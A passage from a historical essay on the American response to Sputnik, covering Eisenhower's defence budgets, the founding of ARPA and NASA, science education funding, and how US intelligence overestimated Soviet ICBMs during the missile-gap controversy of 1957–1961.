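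At the council meeting three days later, Eisenhower said that a group sitting in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole programme regardless of its effect on the people. Secretary Dulles objected that the United States could "write off" its European allies if it built shelters they could not afford. He added that the Soviet Union had made its greatest territorial gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was at its height. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957), the president closed by wondering how long the panel's findings would stay secret.

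Details of the report reached the press within a month. On 20 December the *Washington Post* published a long account by Chalmers Roberts, who wrote that the panel had portrayed the United States as being in "the gravest danger in its history". When the National Security Council discussed publication in January, Vice President Nixon saw little harm in releasing the recommendations, because most had already appeared in the *Post*. Only the timetable of American vulnerability still seemed dangerous to reveal. The council called for further studies during 1958. According to the congressional foreword of 1976, the report led to a slight rise in defence spending but had no immediate effect on strategic programmes or civil defence. It had more influence on politics, because it gave Democrats an apparently authoritative basis for claiming that there was a missile gap.

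### How much defence money the alarm added

Before Sputnik, the Pentagon's draft budget for fiscal 1959 would have cut the Army from 18 divisions to 14 and the bomber command from 50 wings to 43 to keep spending within $38 billion. On 14 October, Neil McElroy, the new defence secretary, said he would rather not treat that figure as a rigid ceiling. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957), Eisenhower agreed and said he had never wanted anyone to call it one.

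On 11 November McElroy brought him a list of additions for fiscal 1959, which the State Department record sets out:

- $700 million for military and civilian pay
- $385 million for Polaris, including two submarines
- $200 million to disperse the bombers and get them into the air faster
- $150 million for intermediate-range missiles
- $100 million for space projects

Almost half of this $1.5 billion was for pay. Eisenhower had supported pay changes the year before to keep technicians and junior officers in the services, so Sputnik at most made that item easier to approve. He named pay and the protection of bombers as the two most important proposals on the list.

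The services wanted far more. At the council meeting of 14 November, officials totaled the requests they had heard at about $4.8 billion. Eisenhower recalled that only two and a half years earlier the Joint Chiefs had told him $38 billion a year would meet the country's minimum needs. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 345th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) also gives the Pentagon's estimate that the Gaither panel's top priorities would cost $2.8 billion in fiscal 1959 alone.

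On 5 December, Eisenhower and McElroy decided to ask Congress for a further $1.26 billion for fiscal 1958 to speed up Polaris and other missiles, disperse the bombers and build radar to detect a missile attack. That would bring new spending authority for the year to $36.6 billion, and they planned $38.8 billion for fiscal 1959. Eisenhower said that about two-thirds of the supplementary money was "more to stabilize public opinion" than to meet a real need for acceleration. McElroy agreed, according to the State Department record.

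If Eisenhower was referring to the $1.26 billion, he thought about $840 million of it unnecessary on military grounds. His estimate is unusually direct evidence of overinvestment because he approved the spending himself. He was responding mostly to other people's belief in a gap. He did not believe the Soviet Union had the lead his critics described, but he expected Congress and the public to act as if it did.

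The sum was small, however, at about 2 per cent of annual defence spending. It was also authority to sign contracts, with the cash paid out over several years. By 23 October the Pentagon had calculated that it needed to spend $38.6 billion in fiscal 1958 just to pay its bills on time, and the figure was the same on 5 December.

Cornell University Press attributes a defence increase of about $2 billion to Sputnik, the Gaither Report and Democratic claims of a missile gap. That probably overstates their effect. Earlier in 1957 Eisenhower had asked Congress for at least $38 billion and received less than $36 billion, so most of the planned increase restored what he had wanted before Sputnik. Prices had also risen by about 6 per cent since officials first set the $38 billion figure. Neither the Vanguard explosion nor the *Post* article can explain the totals, because Eisenhower and McElroy agreed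 them the day before the explosion and two weeks before the article. Johnson's hearings had been running for ten days by then.

Missile spending had started to climb well before Sputnik, rising from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957 by Cornell's figures. Von Braun, who had an interest in higher spending, said the time was lost between 1945 and 1951, when the United States had no significant ballistic missile programme.

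### Two new agencies

Critics blamed rivalry between the services for the American delay, and Eisenhower partly agreed. In October McElroy was already thinking of running missile defence research from his own office to keep the services from fighting over it. In February 1958 he created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and put all military space work under it. Its opening budget is usually given as about $520 million, though much of that paid for projects the services had already begun. The services were also advertising projects that nobody had approved. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that the physicist Herbert York told Eisenhower early that year that Army and Air Force statements about satellites were still "in the talking stage".

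Eisenhower at first wanted to keep all space work in the Defense Department because he thought its main value for some years would be military. When a Republican senator argued on 4 February for sending a probe to the Moon, Eisenhower replied that he would "rather have a good Redstone than hit the moon". His science advisers, led by James Killian, whom he had appointed as his full-time adviser in November, wanted a civilian agency. Meanwhile, senators were proposing to put space work under the Atomic Energy Commission or a new department of science, so the White House risked losing the initiative.

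By March Killian had persuaded Eisenhower to build the new agency around the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a civilian research body founded in 1915. He sent the proposal to Congress on 2 April and signed the law creating the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) on 29 July. NASA opened on 1 October and took over civilian space projects from ARPA. Its budget for fiscal 1959 was about $330 million, roughly three times what its predecessor had received the year before. Some of this was existing money that came with projects transferred from the Defense Department. The much larger NASA budgets of the 1960s came mainly from the later decision to land people on the Moon.

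### Education and research

Eisenhower's plan to improve science teaching was also older than Sputnik. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that the administration had turned to mathematics and science because a bill to build classrooms had no chance of passing after two years of fights over desegregation amendments. Sputnik made the plan urgent and gave it a name that few members of Congress wanted to vote against. The administration's programme of January 1958 would have cost $1.6 billion over four years, including extra money for the National Science Foundation, which funds university research and science training.

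Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958. It authorised roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. He had asked for 10,000 college scholarships a year, but the House of Representatives moved that money into low-interest loans. He was not disappointed, because he thought loans encouraged self-reliance.

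Accounts of the Foundation's growth vary widely. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, says the Foundation's funding tripled in a year and rose more than tenfold by the end of the decade. The table gives rounded appropriations for the Foundation, alongside total federal spending on research and development (R&D). Fiscal 1958 began in July 1957, three months before Sputnik's launch.

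| Fiscal year | National Science Foundation | All federal R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $16 million | $3.4 billion |
| 1957 | $40 million | $4.5 billion |
| 1958 | $50 million | $5.0 billion |
| 1959 | $135 million | $5.8 billion |
| 1960 | $155 million | $7.7 billion |

The National Science Foundation received its first large budget increase, from $16 million to $40 million, in the year before Sputnik. Its budget grew by a factor of about 2.7 in the year after the launch, and more than tripled between fiscal 1957 and 1959. By 1960 it was about four times the 1957 level, and later in the 1960s it approached $500 million, a roughly tenfold rise.

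Total federal R&D spending rose almost as fast before the launch as after it, by about 21 per cent a year from 1956 to 1958 and 24 per cent a year from 1958 to 1960. Most of it was military, and much of the growth came from missile programmes that Eisenhower had made a top priority in the mid-1950s. Definitions differ, so these totals are only a guide. Eisenhower told reporters in October 1957 that military R&D alone cost $5.2 billion a year, which is more than the table's total for the whole government. He was probably counting development work that other tallies treated as weapons procurement. Sputnik's effect is much easier to see in the Foundation's budget, which was about 2 per cent of total federal R&D spending in 1959.

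### The argument over Eisenhower's judgement

Most historians now think Eisenhower was right about missiles. Robert Divine, in *The Sputnik Challenge*, calls Eisenhower's refusal to back hasty or extreme measures "fully justified". On this view, he resisted a programme that would have cost $44 billion over five years and agreed to spend a much smaller sum, which he still thought largely unnecessary. He also avoided buying hundreds of early missiles that needed fuelling just before launch. Solid-fuelled missiles, which could stand ready in protected silos, would soon make those models obsolete.

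Divine nevertheless faults Eisenhower for failing to convince Americans that they were safe. Eisenhower was at a disadvantage because his best evidence was secret. Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from high altitude, and Eisenhower refused because he wanted to protect the flights. But he also made poor use of what he could say publicly. At the press conference of 9 October he said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but only after saying he wished the American missile programme were further ahead.

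A more serious criticism of Eisenhower is that he undervalued prestige. On 10 October, Arthur Larson, director of the United States Information Agency, warned that repeated defeats like the satellite would together do tremendous damage. He said the United States should plan to achieve some of the next breakthroughs first, such as putting a person in orbit or reaching the Moon. Christian Herter of the State Department called the first foreign reactions "pretty somber". Eisenhower replied that the country could not set up a vast programme of basic research and try to outdo the Russians in every part of it, and that a military posture the Soviets would respect mattered most.

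Eisenhower did care about prestige. At that same meeting he asked whether American standing would suffer if the Vanguard satellite stayed up for less time than Sputnik, and NASA (2023) describes him as fearing that the Soviet Union could now claim leadership in a major field of technology. He and Larson disagreed about how much prestige was worth. Larson's case was stronger for the first satellite than for an open-ended race, because the United States could have launched first, at little cost, with a rocket it already had. Eisenhower later admitted that, in hindsight, it would have been easier to use the Redstone from the beginning. An American satellite in 1956 might have prevented much of the alarm and spending that followed. It might also have drawn a Soviet protest about overflight, and the United States would then have lost the precedent that Sputnik set in its favor.

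### What the education and research money achieved

William Davidow, who later ran Intel's microprocessor division, was deciding between business and science when a professor announced Sputnik's launch in class. He told an interviewer, quoted in Distillations' *Sputnik Fever* (2014), that he decided he "owed it to my country to be a scientist". He credits the satellite rather than a grant. Similar stories about Sputnik's effect on education are easy to find, and they show that the launch influenced some careers, but not how many people would have chosen science anyway or whether federal money made the difference.

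American universities awarded fewer than 9,000 doctorates in 1958 and almost 30,000 in 1970. The new fellowships and research grants must have contributed to this growth, since they paid for many graduate students. But college enrolment was also growing quickly for other reasons, and for much of the 1960s students could defer military service. Isolating the effect of the National Defense Education Act would require comparing students or universities that received its money with similar ones that did not.

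Some results of the research spending are easier to trace. The United States had put 31 satellites into orbit by the end of 1960. Early in 1958 the administration separated the CORONA reconnaissance programme from the Air Force's slower satellite programme, and in August 1960 CORONA returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. ARPA later funded the ARPANET, a computer network that began operating in 1969 and led to the internet, though nobody had planned this in 1958.

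## How intelligence overestimated Soviet missiles, 1957–1961

In the four years after Sputnik, most American intelligence forecasts of how many Soviet ICBMs would be ready to fire were far too high. The agencies could track test flights, but they knew very little about where the Soviet Union was building launch sites or whether it was building many.

### Five hundred missiles

In December 1957, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have its first ICBMs in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, called this projection the greatest overestimate of the period in a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

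Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, cites an estimate of 12 November 1957 that the Soviet Union would have about 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by late 1962, or by late 1961 with a crash programme. He traces the number to the bomber gap. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviet Union would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy its presumed targets. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan argues, Air Force intelligence replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. The match suggests that the figure came from an assumption about Soviet aims, because nobody had found a launch site outside the test range. It does not prove that the analysts were being deceptive, since a planner with the same list of targets might want a similar number of either weapon.

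By August 1958 the CIA had counted six Soviet ICBM tests. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave Senator Stuart Symington this figure and a forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs within two to three years of deploying its first ten. Symington saw that so few tests were inconsistent with such a large and rapid deployment, since the United States expected to make about 100 test flights of its own ICBM, the Atlas, by the time it had 64 in service.

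In *Letter From Senator Symington to Eisenhower*, Symington concluded that the CIA was missing most Soviet long-range missile tests. One of his sources put the total at about 80 and another at about 55. He had already raised the matter with Dulles, together with Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas and stood to gain from a larger American programme. Dulles had an interagency committee look for the extra tests. It found none, and suggested that Lanphier's informants had counted shorter-range missiles, which the radar in Turkey could also detect.

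Symington correctly saw that the test count contradicted the forecast, but he wrongly trusted the forecast. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff concluded that the test count was right and the forecast was wrong. According to Kaplan, they were slow to abandon the forecast because they had no data for a new one.

### What the Hyland panel's count changed

In August 1959 Dulles reconvened a panel of missile specialists named after one of its members, Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. When the panel had last met, in November 1958, the Soviet Union had carried out ten ICBM tests, and the panel had expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. By the time it met again, there had been only 15 more.

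The shortage of Soviet tests led the panel to conclude that the missile programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace and could produce an early deployment of only about ten missiles. This overturned the agencies' earlier belief in a crash programme. The panel's view of the eventual force changed much less than its view of the timetable, and it still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 ICBMs in service by late 1962.

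The agencies adopted the panel's view of the pace in NIE 11-8-59, issued in February 1960, and made launchers their main measure for the first time. They based the low end of their range on the output of one factory and the high end on that of two. The CIA history in Bird and Bird compares these projections with the true numbers, which analysts worked out later from the record of the whole Soviet programme in the 1960s.

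| Date | Actual launchers | Agreed projection of launchers | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

From 1961 onwards, the agreed projection was proportionally more accurate for later years, unlike most forecasts. It was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, about seven to nine times for mid-1962 and four to five times for mid-1963. The Soviet Union did eventually build a substantial ICBM force, but it started later than the agencies expected and used a different missile. The proportional error was therefore largest for 1961, the year in which the agencies thought American bombers would be most exposed.

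### A good rocket and a poor weapon

Western analysts called the first Soviet ICBM the SS-6. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), an annex to the national estimate of that June, describes it as about twice as bulky as the Atlas. The SS-6 used liquid propellants that crews could not keep in the missile, so each site had to store at least five large railway tank cars' worth for every missile. The missile could travel long distances only by rail, and it needed guidance equipment on the ground near the launcher. The agencies thought a launching complex would take 18 to 24 months to build.

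American analysts later concluded that sometime in 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6s and press on with better missiles. One of these, the SS-7, used fuel that could be stored and needed far fewer support facilities. Analysts saw little sign of this decision in the SS-6 tests, which continued and were mostly reliable. They assumed that a country that kept testing a reliable missile intended to deploy it widely.

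The Soviet Union may also have been interested in the rocket because it launched satellites and space probes. The Hyland panel's agenda included whether the Soviets were putting space flight ahead of ICBMs, and according to O'Daly, British intelligence had a report that they were. The panel still did not doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy the SS-6.

Factory estimates made a large force look plausible. In June 1961 the agencies had still not identified the plant that made the missiles, so they worked from what one large factory could do:

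1. It began production in early 1959 and reached a peak of 10 to 15 missiles a month by mid-1960.
2. If output rose evenly over those 18 months, it would have built about 90 to 135 missiles by then.
3. A further year at the peak rate would add 120 to 180, for a total of 210 to 315. The agencies' own total was 200 to 300.
4. After allowing for tests, space launches and other uses, they were left with 125 to 200 missiles for the operational force in mid-1961.

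The calculation resembles the one the Air Force had made for the Bison bomber in 1955. It shows what a factory could have produced if it had received a large order, but the agencies had no evidence of one. They acknowledged that launch-site construction, rather than missile production, now limited the pace of deployment.

In June, the intelligence agencies had evidence for far fewer missile sites than they estimated. They thought the Soviet Union had probably started at least two to four sites in 1957–1959, and that a typical site had four or six launchers, which implies 8 to 24 launchers. Yet they estimated that 50 to 100 were operational, at 10 to 15 sites, partly because of their sense of the programme's pace and partly to allow for sites they had probably missed. Three months later they lowered the total to 10 to 25, close to what the direct evidence in June had implied. Some of that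 agreement was luck, because the Soviet Union had abandoned construction in 1959 at Polyarnyy Ural, one of the two best-documented sites.

### When finding nothing is evidence

According to the CIA review, estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of deployment did not mean no missiles were deployed. They had reason to be cautious, since Soviet officials moved missile equipment at night and turned Western observers away. Eisenhower had also suspended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control.

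But a failed search is still evidence, and its weight depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose analysts think a large programme and a small one equally likely. They expect their search to find clear signs of a large programme 60 per cent of the time, and of a small one 10 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the programme is large should fall from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent, since

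0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

Repeated failures would lower it further, provided that each search covered new ground or used a new method.

The CIA's analysts saw that a large missile programme would be hard to hide. Edward Proctor, the February 1960 estimate's main author, and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, asked American contractors what missile deployment involved. Inlow concluded that a force of about 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Proctor and Inlow could explain why cameras had missed individual sites, but they could not explain why they had seen so few other signs of such a large effort.

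In a draft briefing of February 1961 that was never published, Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, explained why the agencies had produced numbers at all. He wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal", and that the agencies would have waited for more if the weapon had been less important. They felt they could not wait with the ICBM, which Kent considered the one threat to American security that had no answer.

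### A Soviet maximum and an American plan

The 1957 figure of 500 was an estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not a prediction, but critics compared it with the number the United States planned to build. In his 1958 letter, Symington compared 500 Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961 with American plans for 24 in 1960 and 120 to 130 in 1962. It would have been fairer to compare the 500 with the number the United States could build in a crash programme, or to compare American plans with the number the Soviet Union had actually ordered, which nobody in Washington knew.

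In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the new defence secretary, told a House committee that earlier figures had dealt with "theoretical Soviet capability", whereas the new estimate described what the Soviet Union would probably do. He said there was no missile gap. The explanation was sensible, but its timing looked suspicious. A year earlier his predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States, and a presidential election was ten months away.

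Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a joint hearing on 29 January by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Dulles replied that the new estimate also reflected additional CIA evidence about the Soviet programme. The test count supports him, but the agencies had also changed what they were estimating, so Johnson had good reason to ask. Even the lower forecast of 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961 was well above the 65 Atlas missiles that Symington had listed for that year, so Gates could not easily dismiss the gap altogether.

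The rough hearing angered Dulles. He asked how much work the CIA was doing on the problem and learned that no more than 10 to 12 full-time analysts were studying ICBM deployment. In April 1960 the agency brought together about 30 analysts in a special task force under Proctor. Meanwhile, an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations. It confirmed one, the test range, and classed four as possible and none as probable.

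The review also exposed a failure to share evidence. The Air Force had briefed senior intelligence officials from its own closely held list of suspected sites, which the joint missile committee had not seen. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to formally request the list from his own service. The Air Force eventually supplied it, but the episode is an exception to Stoertz's statement in the CIA review that the agencies shared all their evidence.

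### Whether each service saw what suited it

The missile gap was always a forecast, and the agencies could not agree on a single one in their next estimate, issued on 1 August 1960. For mid-1963, the CIA favored a figure of 400 ICBMs, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes. Most of the agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had only about ten ICBMs deployed at the time, although in February they had forecast 35 launchers for mid-1960.

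By June 1961 the main estimate had fallen, but the agencies still disagreed. The table compares the number of launchers each agency expected with the actual number from the later CIA count.

| Date | Main estimate | State Department | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 50–100 | 75–125 | "a few" | at least 120 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 50–100 | 300 | 38 |
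| Mid-1963 | 150–300 | 200–450 | 100–200 | 550 | 91 |

The pattern fits the suspicion that each service estimated in its own interest. A high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while a low one helped the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. According to Kaplan, CIA and Air Force analysts did not take the low figures seriously, partly for this reason and partly because the Navy's intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

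Yet the Army and Navy made a good argument in June 1961. They said the SS-6 was so large and so dependent on railways that building many launchers would have been a major undertaking, which they thought American intelligence would have detected. They also noted that the Soviet Union usually built a prototype launch site at a test range before, or at the same time as, operational ones. Signs of an ICBM prototype first appeared in 1960. The two services may have accepted this reasoning more readily because it suited them, but it was correct. Their forecasts for 1962 and 1963 were still too high.

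Institutional interest explains less of the shared error of February 1960. The Air Force's figures for mid-1960 and mid-1961 matched the agreed projection or fell within it. Its forecasts rose above the projection for 1962 and 1963, when there was less evidence to constrain them. The State Department, which had no weapons to buy, was also above the main estimate in 1961. It argued that policymakers needed to know the largest force the Soviet Union could possibly have, which it put at 200 launchers, and should not plan only for the most likely one. That was reasonable, provided that readers did not mistake the maximum for a prediction.

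Self-interest better explains why the Air Force held on to high figures for so long. In June 1961 it forecast 1,450 Soviet launchers by mid-1966. Kaplan describes officers at Strategic Air Command, the bomber force, who argued in briefings that the Soviet Union was hiding ICBMs in barns and medieval monasteries. Belief also played a part, because a small missile force made little sense to an intelligence chief who thought Soviet leaders sought world domination.

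British analysts, who worked from some of the same information, also overestimated the Soviet missile force at first. O'Daly argues that Britain did not develop a missile-gap mentality and that bureaucratic interests do not seem to have heavily influenced its estimates. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, which produced agreed assessments for the government, generally expected a longer delay between testing and deployment than American analysts did. But in May 1959 it thought that "hundreds" of Soviet ICBMs might be available by 1962, and the actual number in the summer of 1962 was 38. It later forecast 12 to 20 for 1962 and perhaps 85 to 100 for 1963. The 1963 forecast was very close to the actual number, but by the time the committee made it, Britain had access to American satellite intelligence and reports from a Soviet officer.

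The British also argued about institutional bias in assessments of Soviet missiles. In a 1960 review of military intelligence, Field Marshal Sir Gerald Templer wrote that no air force could assess dispassionately how rockets affected its reason for existing. O'Daly takes him to mean that the Royal Air Force might underestimate Soviet missiles to protect its bombers. The Air Ministry rejected the charge. Since critics could accuse one air force of exaggerating the missile threat and another of playing it down, institutional interest explains little unless they specify which weapons a service was trying to protect or obtain.

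### Khrushchev's boasts

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of Soviet secrecy to exaggerate his country's missile strength. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. In November he said that one factory had produced 250 long-range rockets in a year. He also boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power. The evidence of deliberate deception is much stronger here than for the Moscow air show of 1955.

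The boasts affected the CIA's work. In a paper of June 1959, Proctor and Inlow accepted that the Soviet Union had begun mass-producing missiles. British analysts were more sceptical. In January 1960 they judged that Khrushchev "frequently exaggerates" Soviet missile progress. They had already rejected Soviet press reports of missiles with a range of 8,000 nautical miles because their own evidence did not confirm them.

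American analysts also searched Khrushchev's remarks for clues to how large a missile force he wanted. In late 1960 he privately told officials from allied countries that 300 missiles were enough to "destroy" the United States. The agencies noted in the CIA annex that the remark could be read in several ways, but they took it as a sign that he considered 300 ICBMs a formidable force. It supported their view that the Soviet Union was building towards several hundred launchers.

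Deception explains only part of the error. More than a year before Khrushchev claimed mass production, the agencies had put forward the figure of 500, basing it mainly on Soviet tests and assumed Soviet needs. His boasts were persuasive because they matched what many analysts already expected.

### The 1960 campaign

John F. Kennedy, the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, repeatedly accused the Eisenhower administration of letting the Soviet Union pull ahead. In a television interview that October, he predicted that in the early 1960s the Soviet Union would lead in "those very decisive weapons of war".

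In *Of myths and missiles*, the space historian Day rejects as a myth the frequent claim by Kennedy's defenders that he did not have the secret intelligence and learned the truth only as president. Day cites a letter in which Dulles told Eisenhower that he had briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on 23 July 1960 and covered Soviet missiles and bombers. Dulles gave Johnson, by then Kennedy's running mate, a similar briefing five days later.

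The letter shows that Kennedy was briefed, but it does not record the numbers he heard. When he asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles told him that was a question for the Defense Department. So Kennedy may have left with an estimate of Soviet strength and no American figure to compare it with. The CIA had not disproved the gap, so Dulles could not have told him that it had. According to the CIA review, the forecast of 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was substantially unchanged at the time of the election.

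Day also writes that CIA analysts believed there were no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs. That is close to their count of missiles already deployed in August 1960, but Kennedy was talking about the next few years, for which their forecast was much higher. He could have learned that the agencies disagreed and had found very few launch sites, but he made the October claim without either qualification. The Arms Control Association finds his use of the missile numbers less objectionable than his suggestion that a new president could change the underlying strategic position. It also cites the criticism that he preferred Air Force figures to those the administration gave him.

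Many of the people who advised or supported Kennedy had even less information. Dulles told senators in January 1960 that the Air Force expected faster growth than the other agencies did, so Kaplan goes too far when he says that nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958. They tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs and thought they were being cautious, because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

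### How satellites and a spy settled the count

On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph several suspected ICBM sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia. The loss ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA history, the mission would have identified launch facilities at Plesetsk and at Yur'ya, farther south. A successful flight might therefore have corrected the overestimate sooner.

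CORONA satellites took over the search. The first successful camera mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, although in less detail. Its photographs showed no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. The next successful mission, in December, photographed an ICBM site for the first time. As coverage improved, photo interpreters could check suspected sites. They found that some had nothing to do with ICBMs and that others were at an early stage of construction. The satellites thus began to rule out a large hidden ICBM force, which earlier searches had been unable to do.

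The agencies were also learning why the SS-6 had not appeared in large numbers. On 24 October 1960 a different Soviet missile exploded at the test range, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed that an unusual number of aircraft had flown to the range and that launches had stopped for three months. Test data from February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union had a new ICBM, the SS-7. Because this more practical missile was coming, the Soviet Union had less reason to build dozens of sites for the SS-6.

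Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, contacted Western intelligence in August 1960 and first met his American and British handlers in April 1961. A CIA report of 16 May recorded his statement that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's great ICBM programme hardly existed. Penkovsky also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. Inlow read the first reports and realised that the evidence for large-scale production and deployment "really hadn't been much".

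In June 1961 the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers, although a footnote cited a clandestine source, probably Penkovsky, who had heard senior officers dismiss claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk". Penkovsky could report what his superiors said about the programme, but he could not rule out missiles in every region that had not been photographed. His reports carried more weight once satellite photographs supported them.

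In June and July 1961 satellites photographed two ICBM complexes. The Hyland panel met again in early September and concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 operational launch pads, with perhaps 50 in use or under construction. On 21 September the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States, and that the number would not rise markedly in the coming months. The Air Force still dissented because it expected the Soviet Union to deploy the SS-6 as a stopgap. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had promoted the missile gap, reported in the *Washington Post* that the maximum estimate had fallen from about 200 to "well under 50".

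The September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBMs. According to the CIA review, this range was still somewhat high, and analysts lowered it later. Some accounts wrongly say that the estimate itself gave a figure of four, which comes from the analysts' reconstruction of the Soviet programme. Writers probably make this mistake because they know that the missile gap ended that September and that the true number was four.

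Even the reconstructed count depends on definitions. The CIA table lists four launchers by mid-1960, while the Arms Control Association says the Soviet Union had deployed only two ICBMs by the end of that year. The difference may depend on whether a count includes launchers at the test range, which the agencies thought the Soviet Union could use in a war.

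## The Kennedy missile build-up and what the gap had to do with it

The September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. Within days, President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent the White House a plan for the United States to have 1,887 ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles by mid-1967. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the cost of all long-range nuclear forces, including bombers, at $31.3 billion for fiscal years 1963 to 1967.

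Kennedy ordered more missiles after belief in a missile gap collapsed, which suggests that this belief was not the main cause of the build-up. The gap could still have mattered less directly, through Kennedy's campaign promises or through fear of what the Soviet Union might build next.

### From 80 missiles to almost 1,900

The United States built its force from four kinds of missile. Atlas and Titan were large liquid-fuelled ICBMs, and Minuteman was a smaller solid-fuelled one kept in underground silos. The Air Force called these silos "hard and dispersed", meaning they could withstand a nearby explosion and stood too far apart for one warhead to destroy two. Polaris, also solid-fuelled, went to sea in submarines that carried 16 missiles each.

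Before Sputnik, the Pentagon planned a first deployment of only 80 Atlas and Titan missiles, according to the Gaither Report. Minuteman was still a design study, and the Air Force did not get approval to develop it until February 1958. Eisenhower had approved Polaris, but the Navy did not expect the first submarine to be ready until about 1963. By the time Eisenhower left office, the first submarine had gone on patrol and the planned missile force had grown to about 1,100.

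| Missile | First deployment planned before Sputnik | Eisenhower's plan, January 1961 | McNamara's September 1961 plan for mid-1967 | In place in late 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Titan | 80 | about 250 | 231 | 54 |
| Minuteman | – | 540 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Polaris | no settled total | 304 | 656 | 656 |
| Total | 80 ICBMs | about 1,100 | 1,887 | 1,710 |

Eisenhower's Minuteman figure includes 90 missiles that the Air Force wanted to move around the country on trains, and McNamara's includes 100. The final total fell short of McNamara's plan because the Air Force retired Atlas and Titan I in 1965. Eisenhower did not mean his last budget to set a permanent limit, and Richard Nixon would probably have ordered more missiles too if he had won the 1960 election. Kennedy was therefore not responsible for the whole difference between Eisenhower's January plan and the force of 1967.

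Minuteman became the largest part of the force mainly because it was cheap. McNamara calculated that each one in a silo would cost $5.5 million to buy and operate for five years. A Titan II cost about four times as much and a Minuteman on a train about two and a half times as much. One wing of 45 B-52 bombers, with tankers and air-launched missiles, cost $1.4 billion. The United States could have 250 Minutemen or six Polaris submarines for the same money. At those prices, 1,000 Minutemen would cost about $5.5 billion over five years and 41 Polaris submarines about $9.5 billion, not counting development.

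### What officials knew when they placed the orders

Kennedy announced on 30 January 1961 that he had ordered faster work on Polaris and the rest of the missile programme. McNamara, who had been president of Ford and knew little about defence, had only just begun to review American forces.

A week later McNamara invited Pentagon reporters to a background briefing. In interviews for a television history, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalled telling them that there was a gap, but it favoured the United States. Time's *The Missile Gap Flap* gave a more cautious account, in which he said that the Soviet Union probably had no more ICBMs than the United States at that moment, but did not deny that it might move ahead over the next three years.

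The newspapers reported that the gap no longer existed. This embarrassed Kennedy, who had told the Senate a year earlier that the country was "gambling with our survival". His press secretary said the stories were "absolutely wrong" because the review was unfinished. Time reported that the Republican National Committee's newspaper called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign".

McNamara also recalled that only the Air Force had believed in the gap and that the CIA had agreed with him, but the position in February 1961 was less clear. The agencies' agreed forecast, which the CIA had helped to write, was still 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by the middle of the year. McNamara was right about the missiles that existed, but he did not yet have an official estimate that ruled out a gap later in 1961.

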